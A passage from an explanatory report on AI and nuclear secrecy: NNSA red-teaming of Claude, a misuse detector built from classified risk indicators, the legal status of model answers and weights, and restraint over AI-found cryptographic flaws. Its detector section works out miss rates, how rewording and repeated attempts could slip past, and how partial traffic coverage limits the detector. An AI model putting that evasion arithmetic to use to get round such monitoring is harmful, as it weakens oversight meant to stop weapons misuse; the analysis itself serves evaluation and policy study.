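Export law can also be less strict about publication than about a private transfer. Part 810 and the suppliers' guidelines exempt public information, so a company might need a license to send unclassified reactor technology to one foreign customer but not to publish it. But Part 810 covers only unclassified technology, and publishing RD, SGI or another company's trade secrets would still break the laws that protect them.

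## 2024 to 2026: government experts test AI models and help build a misuse detector

To find out whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an AI company needs to know whether the model's answers are correct. Its staff can't check them because the information required is classified, and the "no comment" rule keeps cleared experts from helping informally.

In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering, covering subjects such as reactor physics, enrichment and the theft of nuclear material. It used another 87 questions that required expert knowledge and extra calculations. On the larger set, o1 did 20% better than GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI concluded that the released version of o1 could not "meaningfully assist" anyone in developing nuclear weapons. But it had used no classified information or Restricted Data (RD), so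 it could not assess some of the steps in developing a weapon, and it wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy (DOE).

A low score on a test like this is more useful than a high one. A model that fails questions about basic reactor physics probably can't help with anything harder. A high score is hard to interpret, because a good engineering student would also get one, and most engineering students can't design a weapon.

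### Testing Claude in a secure environment

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's weapons and nonproliferation agency, has people who can grade the answers. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out whether Claude could contribute to nuclear proliferation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety of Claude Opus 4.6, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Both dates could be right if the agreement came before the tests.

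Anthropic's Marina Favaro said in an October 2025 Wired article that the company had put one of its best models at the time on a top-secret cloud system that Amazon runs for the government. NNSA staff then red-teamed successive versions of Claude there. In such a system, testers can use classified facts in their questions and check the answers against classified documents without the company's staff having to see the classified material.

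NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the nuclear tests. Anthropic can learn that a model has become more worrying, but not which answers worried the testers, so it can't train the model to refuse the questions that led to them. When an AI company hires outside biologists to test a model, it can usually read the conversations and see what went wrong.

Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). In a memorandum the month before, President Biden had called on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August to let the AI Safety Institute, a US government body, test their models for national security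 risks before release.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to cooperate. A week before the tests became public, it had announced a partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the work with NNSA was partly about finding ways to use Claude safely in top-secret environments. The government was therefore testing a product it might want to buy. Outsiders can't check whether this made NNSA's tests more lenient, because neither side publishes the results.

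### Turning secret tests into a list that engineers can use

After about a year of red teaming, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's engineers to read it. Favaro told Wired that the list was controlled but not classified, and that other companies could use it too.

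A list written at this level can't include a particular measurement if it is secret, although NNSA may be able to name the general subject. A detector built from the list can therefore recognize a suspicious subject or kind of request, but it can't determine whether the model's answer was correct. It may treat a useless answer and a dangerous one the same way.

DOE's booklet of RD indicators has a similar limit. Its readers can refer documents they are unsure about to DOE, but Anthropic's staff can't send every student's question about fission to the government.

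Anthropic's engineers turned the list into a misuse detector. Real conversations would have been the best test, but Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data and NNSA had to protect classified information. So NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the detector and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the detector and repeated the process.

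This was a sensible way around the secrecy on both sides, but it made the test easier than real use. NNSA's advice shaped the detector, the prompts and the labels, so the test could show whether the detector applied NNSA's list correctly, but not whether the list was complete. Repeatedly adjusting a program to do well on the same test examples can also make it look better than it is. Developers usually guard against this by keeping some examples back until the end, but Anthropic's description of the process doesn't mention any.

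### What the test results can prove

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the detector had caught 94.8% of the synthetic weapons queries and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic called the result preliminary and said only that there were "hundreds" of prompts, but FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300.

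These percentages show roughly how many of the prompts were benign. The detector's only mistakes were missed weapons queries, which made up 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all prompts. Weapons queries were therefore 3.8/5.2, or about 73%, of the test. The remaining 27% were benign, or about 80 prompts if there were 300 in total. A test of 316 prompts would fit all the published figures, with 219 of 231 weapons queries caught and all 85 benign prompts passed.

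Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the detector flagged 3.7% of harmless nuclear conversations, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.963^80) of flagging none of the 80. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore rules out false-positive rates above roughly 3.7% but not lower ones, and even that assumes the synthetic prompts resembled what real people write.

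The difference between zero and 3.7% is large when a company has many users. The table shows what various rates would mean for a million conversations. The last column assumes that ten of the million are really about building a weapon and that the detector catches 94.8% of those. Ten is an illustrative number because Anthropic has not published a figure.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flagged conversations that are real |
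|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | About 1 in 2 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |

The bottom row almost certainly overstates the false alarms in ordinary traffic. The test measured how well the detector tells harmless nuclear conversations from dangerous ones, and most people who use Claude aren't discussing nuclear technology. If one conversation in a thousand touches on it, and the detector ignores the rest, a 3.7% rate would produce only 37 false alarms per million conversations. But those 37 would mostly affect students, engineers, doctors and journalists with good reasons to ask. Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign nuclear prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate for this group is below 0.1%.

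The detector missed 12 of 231 weapons queries, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Someone can also reword a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the detector, a person would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 13 attempts. They would also set off the detector about a dozen times, and a company reviewing the whole account would probably notice. A detector with this error rate is therefore better at finding persistent users than at blocking any single answer.

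The detector's usefulness also depends on the share of conversations it checks. In August 2025 Anthropic was running it as an experiment on "a percentage of Claude traffic" and did not publish the percentage. If it covered a tenth of all conversations, the chance of catching any single weapons conversation would be about 9.5%, even if the detector worked as well as it had in the laboratory.

### False alarms about the news

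Anthropic soon found that the detector wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events in the Middle East. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and many people wanted to know about enrichment and how close Iran was to a bomb. Anthropic's synthetic examples had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and it found real conversations "more complex and surprising".

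Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, a method in which an AI model summarizes flagged conversations and then reviews them together. A question about enrichment can look suspicious on its own, but it is much more likely to be harmless when many people ask similar questions in the same week and mention the same news. With this context, the system identified the conversations correctly.

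The correction makes the detector more practical, because a false alarm does little harm if another program clears it before anyone blocks the user. But the second step can also make mistakes, because a person with bad intentions might ask about the same news as everyone else, and a summary could leave out the detail that made the conversation dangerous. The 94.8% and the zero false positives describe only the first stage, and Anthropic did not publish how often the combined system is right.

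Anthropic's monitoring of its own coding agents gives some idea of how such a system works at a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a model that watches for harmful actions by these agents flags about 10,000 cases a week. Another model removes common false alarms, and a tool summarizes the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and only about 20 of the full transcripts each week. That monitor looks for a different problem, so its numbers don't carry over to nuclear conversations, but a company with a similar system for those conversations would also depend on software to clear most of the flags.

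The detector's successes are harder to assess. During routine tests, some of Anthropic's red teamers entered deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the detector was running, and it flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers weren't trying to help validate the detector. But they were employees imitating an attacker, and Anthropic did not publish how many prompts they wrote or whether any got through. It also did not report catching anyone actually trying to build a weapon, though such people may be so rare that there were none to catch.

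### Can a model reveal secrets it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, told Wired that the exercise might prove very little. She argued that if Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, it might have contained no secrets, so NNSA's failure to extract any would not show that the testers had asked the right questions. She thought a detector based on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate. She also saw no scientific support for the idea that Anthropic's models would develop nuclear abilities without further training.

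Her argument about the tests is sound if NNSA found nothing. But the results are secret, and NNSA may have found answers that worried it. The public can't tell whether the risk indicators came from things Claude produced or from what NNSA already knew about weapons programs.

Her claim about training data is weaker. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no access to secrets either, and their design was apparently credible. Their success shows that people can reach sensitive conclusions without seeing sensitive documents, though it doesn't prove that a language model can.

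Newer evidence comes from biology, where researchers can test this more openly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five teams each paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the five biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model apparently gave the non-specialists much of what they lacked, even though it had no special access to secrets.

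The exercise was small and covered a defensive task in a field with a huge public literature. The same document also has evidence for Khlaaf's position. When experts tested whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, they found errors of scale and numbers the model had guessed. People who already knew the subject were more likely to catch these mistakes. A nuclear amateur would find such mistakes even harder to catch, because many of the facts needed to check them are classified.

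Khlaaf also told Wired that language models fail at basic mathematics, which matters in a field where small errors can be disastrous. Models have improved greatly at mathematics since 2025, so this objection no longer gives much reason to dismiss the risk.

Anthropic replied in the same article that much of its safety work, including the detector, is meant to deal with future risks before they appear. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that current models can't do much harm, but it doesn't fully answer her point about testing. If the models NNSA tested were too weak to reveal anything, a list based on those tests might omit ways a stronger model could help. NNSA would have to keep testing new models and updating the list.

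Khlaaf has a broader complaint about how AI companies measure safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) point out that Cold War risk analyses for nuclear systems helped establish how much risk society would accept from dangerous technology. Governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI, and they argue that the public should help set them. In an AI Now Institute statement about military AI, Khlaaf criticized the "erosion of tried-and-true evaluation approaches". Neither publication is about Anthropic's detector, but the criticism applies to it because there was no agreed standard for checking Anthropic's judgment that 94.8% struck the right balance.

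### Trusting a list that outsiders can't read

Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, was more sympathetic. He told Wired that the danger was worth taking seriously, although most current models did not worry him much. He could imagine a model helping someone by combining information from scattered physics papers. But he wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail what kind of misuse it feared. He also warned that secrecy makes everyone else rely heavily on the people who decide what goes into such a detector.

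Because NNSA wrote its list of warning signs for use outside the government, engineers at another AI company could in principle read it and find obvious gaps. The public still can't read it, for good reason, since publishing the list would also tell people what to avoid typing. But the same secrecy would keep the public from knowing if the list was too broad. If NNSA had included ordinary reactor engineering, for example, users would notice only that Claude had become less helpful, with no way to find out why.

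Independent experts with clearances could check the list without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a similar proposal for Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarks of advanced AI models. The proposal criticizes the order for having the same authority set the standards and verify them, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends letting federally funded research centers act as third-party assessors.

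NNSA has a similar double role in Anthropic's project, because it wrote the indicators and checked the detector's labels. The recommendation would be harder to follow here, since most of DOE's national laboratories are themselves federally funded research centers and some of them helped build the detector. Independent reviewers would need to know as much about weapons as those laboratories' scientists but not have worked on the project. Few such people exist outside DOE, though retired weapons scientists or experts from Britain's program might qualify with the necessary clearances.

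### What developers published in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It relies on NNSA for them and doesn't publish the results. The Opus 4.6 system card gives detailed scores for virology tasks but doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 was better at helping with a nuclear weapon than the previous model.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its list of highest-priority dangers. Its *Risk Report* covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. Anthropic chose these partly based on how much damage a threat could do, how likely it was, and whether AI would clearly add to the risk. It did not explain in the report why it left out nuclear weapons. A likely reason is that a would-be bomb maker still has to get plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a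 chatbot can't supply, whereas someone with biological knowledge needs materials that are less rare.

The safety evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, cover chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on nuclear risks and omits even the short description of the partnership that appeared in February. These omissions don't show that NNSA stopped testing, because Anthropic never published the results of those tests.

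OpenAI has also made nuclear risk a lower priority. In April 2025, it revised its safety framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats from the categories it formally tracks to a group it would study further. Google DeepMind kept nuclear weapons in its September 2025 framework, but set a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. If a model falls below that threshold, readers can't tell from the overall result whether its nuclear tests were demanding or very simple.

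Anthropic wanted other companies to use the detector. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, and Favaro told Wired she hoped it would become a voluntary standard. Major developers already share a virology test through the Forum, according to Anthropic, but no developer besides Anthropic is publicly known to have adopted the nuclear detector. A company would have to get the controlled list, build or adapt its own detector and pay to run it on its users' conversations. It would get little public credit because it couldn't reveal much about how the detector worked. Developers of open-weight models couldn't use it on the copies that other people run.

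### The dispute with the Trump administration

A political dispute complicated NNSA's work with Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can stop military contractors from doing business with it. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, retired general Jack Shanahan warned that "everyone loses in the end" and pointed out that agencies were already using Claude widely, including for classified work.

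The order put the testing of Claude for nuclear risks in doubt, although the quarrel was not about that testing. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", but did not mention the detector or the red teaming (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). DOE could have exempted the tests, since checking whether a model is dangerous is different from using it for office work. But the testers still had to run Claude on a government system, so a strict reading of the order would have stopped them by late August.

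Axios' *They screwed us* (June 2026) describes the White House as having led a thaw in relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, before a new conflict led to Anthropic's models going offline. According to the article, personal hostility between the two sides contributed to that conflict. NNSA's testers were not involved, but their access to new models depends on cooperation between Anthropic and the government.

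Anthropic has also listed the detector among "past projects" with DOE, on a page about the department's Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research. On the same page, Anthropic says it hopes for a larger partnership. The company announced that partnership in December 2025, before the dispute, and two months later it still described NNSA's evaluations as continuing, so "past" probably refers to building the detector and not to testing the models.

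As of December 2026, public documents do not show whether NNSA still tests new versions of Claude. Anthropic can run the detector without the agency's help, since it already has the list and the software. But its newest models are much more capable than the ones NNSA was testing when it wrote the list, and Anthropic's staff aren't allowed to see the information they would need to update the list.

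## 2025 and 2026: could a model's answers or weights be Restricted Data?

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested whether Claude's answers were dangerous. Some answers could also be illegal, because the Atomic Energy Act has no exception for people who use software to create Restricted Data (RD).

Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton University, argue that the Act may well apply to language models. They rely on the born-secret doctrine, under which it doesn't matter how someone arrived at the information. They compare a model to Howard Morland, the writer in the *Progressive* case, who combined published facts with interviews, because a model also combines facts from many public sources. If a model tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb, they argue, its developer may have communicated RD, and they see a "high chance" that the developer would be liable.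 They also argue that the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be secret from the moment training put the information in them.

The Act's definition supports them on the origin of the information, because it covers "all data" on its subjects. The comparison with Morland is weaker, because the judge in that case also identified concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and no higher court reviewed his decision. To do what Morland did, a model would have to go beyond repeating an encyclopedia's account of fission and combine facts into something that a weapons designer would recognize as new to the public. People outside the government have no reliable way to tell whether any model has done that.

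Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's answers, but only the Department of Energy (DOE) could then declare a new fact to be RD.

### What the developer has to know

The main criminal provision, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data" and passes it to another person. Someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used that way can get up to ten years and a $50,000 fine. The provision also lists a "model" alongside sketches, plans and instruments, so Congress presumably meant a physical one.

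A company that sells a chatbot to the public rarely intends to injure the country, so prosecutors would have to rely on "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson think developers may have supplied the evidence for this themselves. They quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic repeated an earlier warning that advanced models might pose real nuclear and biological risks within two or three years, and said those risks were now much closer. Such a warning would help the government's case if a court followed the *Progressive* judge, who seemed to infer the publisher's state of mind from the danger of the information.

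The statute's wording is more demanding, requiring reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause harm. A general warning about future models is weak evidence of what one customer will do with one answer. The case against a company would be much stronger if its misuse detector had flagged a conversation as weapons-related and the company had still allowed the answer. This standard also gives developers a reason not to test for nuclear risks or publish their concerns, because doing so creates evidence against them. Avoiding the tests may not protect them, though, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

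The user faces less legal risk. Under the U.S. Code, acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so a student who asks a question out of curiosity does not violate that provision by reading the answer.

Another provision of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, may matter more to the largest developers. It covers current and former government employees, contractors and licensees, and the people who work for them. They break the law if they knowingly give RD to someone not authorized to receive it, and know or have reason to believe that it is RD, even if they expect no harm. The provision applies to contractors of any federal agency and to "any Restricted Data", with no exception for information they worked out independently of the contract. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all had government contracts, so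 the provision could cover them, even after those contracts end.

The word "knowingly" is a serious obstacle, though, because a company whose computers send out millions of answers a day doesn't know what most of them contain. That defense weakens once an employee has read a particular answer and suspected it was secret.

### Whether the answer is classified at all

Prosecutors would also have to show that the answer was RD. If a private party generated the information, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy has to decide personally, and in writing, that it is RD. The decision applies to information rather than particular documents, so one decision about an enrichment method could cover every answer that described the method. DOE's 2001 decision about the SILEX laser process applied to information in the same way.

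The requirement still makes it harder to argue that a model's answer can become secret without any official acting, at least if the answer contains something new. If the answer only repeats a fact from a classification guide, DOE may not need to make a new decision. The developer usually can't tell which situation it is in because it has no access to the guides.

Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations also refers to information that "persons in the United States" generate privately. Its definition of a person includes companies and foreign governments but not machines, so DOE would have to decide whether the developer or the user had generated a model's answer. That decision could determine whether the Secretary has any power over the answer. If a user in Paris gets an answer from an American company's model, for example, only the company is in the United States.

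Capable models could also change how DOE applies its criterion on widely known information, which includes facts that are "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". A combination of facts that once took an expert months to find is more "readily apparent" if anyone can get it by asking a model. If several companies' models can produce it from public text, DOE would struggle to explain what secrecy would protect.

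The criterion would help a developer less if its model were the first to produce the answer, because the information would not yet be widely known. DOE would also have to weigh the other criteria. Still, this criterion suggests that born-secret controls on model answers would become less credible as more models reached the same level. Zhang and Henderson also see this problem, and end their article by asking whether governments should focus less on restricting information and more on the steps people would have to take after getting it.

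### Weights as classified matter

A file of weights easily qualifies as "matter" under Part 1045, and it would be classified matter if it "contains or reveals classified information." As of July 2026, the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations did not mention AI models or weights, so whether the file is classified would depend on how DOE or a court interpreted "contains" and "reveals."

Memorization is the easiest case. If a developer's training data included a leaked secret report and the model can repeat a passage from it, the weights contain that passage in roughly the way a compressed file contains a document, even though nobody can read it directly. The government would already have classified the passage, and the leak would not have declassified it.

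It is much less clear whether the weights are Restricted Data when the model works out a secret while answering. Before the user asks, the weights hold only public facts and a general ability to combine them. If that made them classified, a laptop with some physics textbooks and a good simulation program might be classified too. "Reveals" is broader than "contains" and might cover a file from which anyone could get the secret with one simple question. But if an expert has to ask fifty precise questions and throw out the wrong answers, the expert has done much of the work, and it would be odd to say that the file revealed the result.

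Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer can filter out nuclear secrets from a model's answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret and not the model. Open weights are different because users can run them without the developer's filters.

This distinction makes practical sense but fits the regulation badly. If the weights contain RD, a filter doesn't remove it, just as locking a secret document in a safe doesn't declassify it. The filter does affect whether the company communicates the information to anyone, which is what the criminal law punishes. DOE officials told Congress in 1980 that private citizens may possess RD, so a company could perhaps legally keep such weights on its own servers. Giving a copy to a cloud provider, a contractor or a foreign engineer would be riskier, particularly after DOE had told the company that the weights were classified.

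They also raise the possibility that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be secret. That would be very hard to apply, because a model spreads what it learns across many weights and each weight helps with many subjects, so a developer can't cleanly remove a secret. Further training can make a model less likely to discuss something, but the developer would need to know what the secret was, and then need a cleared expert to check that it was gone.

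### What a court could order

The government can ask a court to stop someone who is about to disclose RD, as it did with *The Progressive*. Such an order would matter more than later punishment if a developer were about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American free-speech law would treat such orders. Mark and Scher work at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two groups concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models. Their paper is about AI in general, but much of its analysis applies to nuclear information.

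Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use for training, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which nobody reads and which serve as instructions to a machine. They rely on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government license to publish his encryption program. The courts gave some protection to the version that people could read. Mark and Scher compare weights to the version that only a computer can use. However, the case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

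They think the First Amendment probably also protects a model's answers. The model has no free-speech rights, but its user does, and the Supreme Court has held that people have a right to receive speech as well.

The legal test also depends on what kind of restriction the government wants. An order forbidding someone to publish particular material is a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume is unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, which is Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, but lawyers usually cite his test. A licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing any model, is an "administrative prior restraint" and easier to defend. It must have clear standards, prompt decisions and a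 right to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

For nuclear information, this would make it very hard to get an order against a specific answer, and somewhat easier to get one against the release of weights. The damage from releasing weights would be irreparable if they revealed a weapon design, but it would not obviously be direct or immediate, because a person with a design still needs the nuclear material.

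I expect a developer's lawyers would attack the distinction between weights and answers. If the government blocks the weights only because of what people could learn from them about bombs, it is restricting them because of their content. Mark and Scher accept that a court might view tests for dangerous text this way. The restriction would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

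Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher compare this training to releasing a dangerous model that anyone can use. The comparison is imperfect, because the people in that case wanted to work directly with named organizations, and the Court left them free to speak independently. Publishing weights is closer to independent speech. A court might also ask why the government needed to block an entire general-purpose model to suppress a small number of facts. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the government could order a filter instead.

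Courts have been more willing to restrict nuclear software when the charge is illegal export. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. Export law may therefore be a more realistic threat than the born-secret doctrine to a developer whose model contains unclassified reactor technology.

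### Enforcement and official guidance

Prosecutors have rarely used the Act's criminal provisions on RD, even when they clearly applied. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for giving Israel documents that included RD about nuclear weapons. It charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act. Such trials are rare partly because prosecutors may have to disclose more secrets to prove their case.

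This problem would be worse with an open-weight model. To show that the weights contained RD, the government might have to identify the questions that produced it and confirm that the answers were right. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could then ask the same questions. Prosecutors could ask the court to keep this evidence secret, but people would learn from the charges alone that the model was worth searching.

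Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to tell developers in advance when a model might become a legal problem. They ask for clear thresholds and an official procedure for testing models. Large companies can talk to officials privately, but a small developer may not know whom to call. Zhang and Henderson would prioritize open-weight models, because their release can't be undone, and AI systems that do research on their own and might reconstruct secrets using other software.

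A binding regulation would take a long time. Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review for an important proposal, then usually 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more for review of the final version. Developers might release several new models in the meantime. Policy statements and interpretations don't need public comment, so DOE could explain much sooner how it reads "contains or reveals".

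Guidance would be difficult to write because a threshold precise enough to help developers could reveal what DOE considers secret. NNSA's list of risk indicators shows that officials can write something useful that uncleared engineers can read. But that list is about recognizing suspicious conversations, and a developer also needs to know whom to contact and what will happen to its model while DOE decides.

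### Whether states can regulate nuclear risks from AI

If the Act covers models' nuclear answers, it may also limit how states can regulate them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which could have made developers liable if their models gave out non-public information that led directly to mass deaths from a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Critics called this a matter for the federal government, and the governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but removed it from the budget bill.

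Zhang and Henderson think the critics may have been right about nuclear weapons. Under field preemption, a state can't regulate a subject that federal law already occupies completely. They argue that the Act has no savings clause (a provision preserving state law) and restricts the same nuclear information that SB 1047 dealt with.

The claim about a savings clause is too broad, because the Act preserves some state powers, including authority over the sale of electricity from nuclear plants. None of those provisions deals with secret information, so the argument might still succeed. But the Supreme Court has not treated the Act as excluding all state law on nuclear dangers. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that the Act did not bar a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law after plutonium from a federally licensed plant contaminated a worker, although the federal government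 regulates the safety of such plants.

A state law that made developers pay after a disaster would resemble the award in *Silkwood*. One that listed nuclear facts models must not reveal would be much more vulnerable to preemption, because it would compete directly with DOE's decisions. Because the Act doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, it could displace only the nuclear part of a bill like SB 1047.

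### Cryptography and voluntary restraint

In 2026 AI companies made sensitive discoveries in cryptography, a field that has no born-secret law. Anthropic at first published its findings. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had developed with an AI model. One weakened a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

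On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more serious discoveries. They had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials had also asked for a pause. The companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were progressing much faster than expected. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Reuters reported, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and that Google's had practically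 stopped in November. The NSA was also considering a first look at important findings, limits on what commercial users could do, and security clearances for people in the AI industry who did sensitive cryptography work.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on December 8 that the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called the agency's action a directive and found its legal authority unclear. Under the ordinary secrecy rules, the government could classify its own analysis of the weaknesses, but it could classify a private company's discovery only if the government owned or controlled the information. It would probably need a contract or a new law to require clearances for people who did no government work.

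| | Nuclear weapons information | Weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Law on private discoveries | DOE can classify them as RD | No equivalent |
| Who can check a discovery | Mainly people with access to secrets | Anyone with the skill and enough computing power |
| What the public can do after a warning | Very little | Replace the weak algorithms |

Voluntary restraint did have some success. According to VandeHei, the secret held for months, and the NSA was able to warn the public and publish instructions for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. No court order was needed, and as far as the public knows, nobody has used the discoveries in an attack.

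The arrangement worked less well as a system of rules. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused, and Reuters could not establish who would enforce the new restrictions. The public had no rule to read and no way to appeal. VandeHei also reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so the companies may have had less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

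One of Reuters' sources said in Geo News that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Foreign laboratories had not agreed to stop. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert. Another source warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, much as inventors without clearances could lose access to theirs under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act.

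Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on research would leave people more exposed to attack. In the 1990s the government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which it would have held the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, which an outsider could do because the research was open. This argument is good for open cryptography but weaker for bomb designs, because publishing a bomb design doesn't help the public fix anything.

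An AI company would also find it harder to copy this kind of restraint for nuclear information. The researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI could test their attacks, so they knew they had found something worth reporting. But if one of their models combined public facts into part of a weapon design, they might not recognize the design.

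## 2024 to 2026: AI companies and reactor licensing documents

A company that wants to build a reactor must give its regulator documents explaining why the plant will be safe. Since 2024, several technology firms have offered AI tools that search or draft these documents. The sensitive information comes from the customer, who must supply it for the tools to work.

AI tools are attractive for reactor licensing because it involves so much paperwork. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent more than 250,000 staff hours on an application from NuScale, which designs small reactors, and evaluated about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026). The government has since set an 18-month limit for licensing commercial designs, according to Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing*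 (2025). AI companies also want faster reviews because their data centers need electricity. Microsoft, for example, supplies a licensing tool and has agreed to buy nuclear power.

### The tools and where their data go

Atomic Canyon, a start-up in San Luis Obispo, California, began by training a family of models called FERMI on about 53 million pages from the NRC's public library, using a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, FERMI is a search engine for technical text that anyone can download. The training exposed little, because the pages were already public and FERMI retrieves documents rather than writing out their contents.

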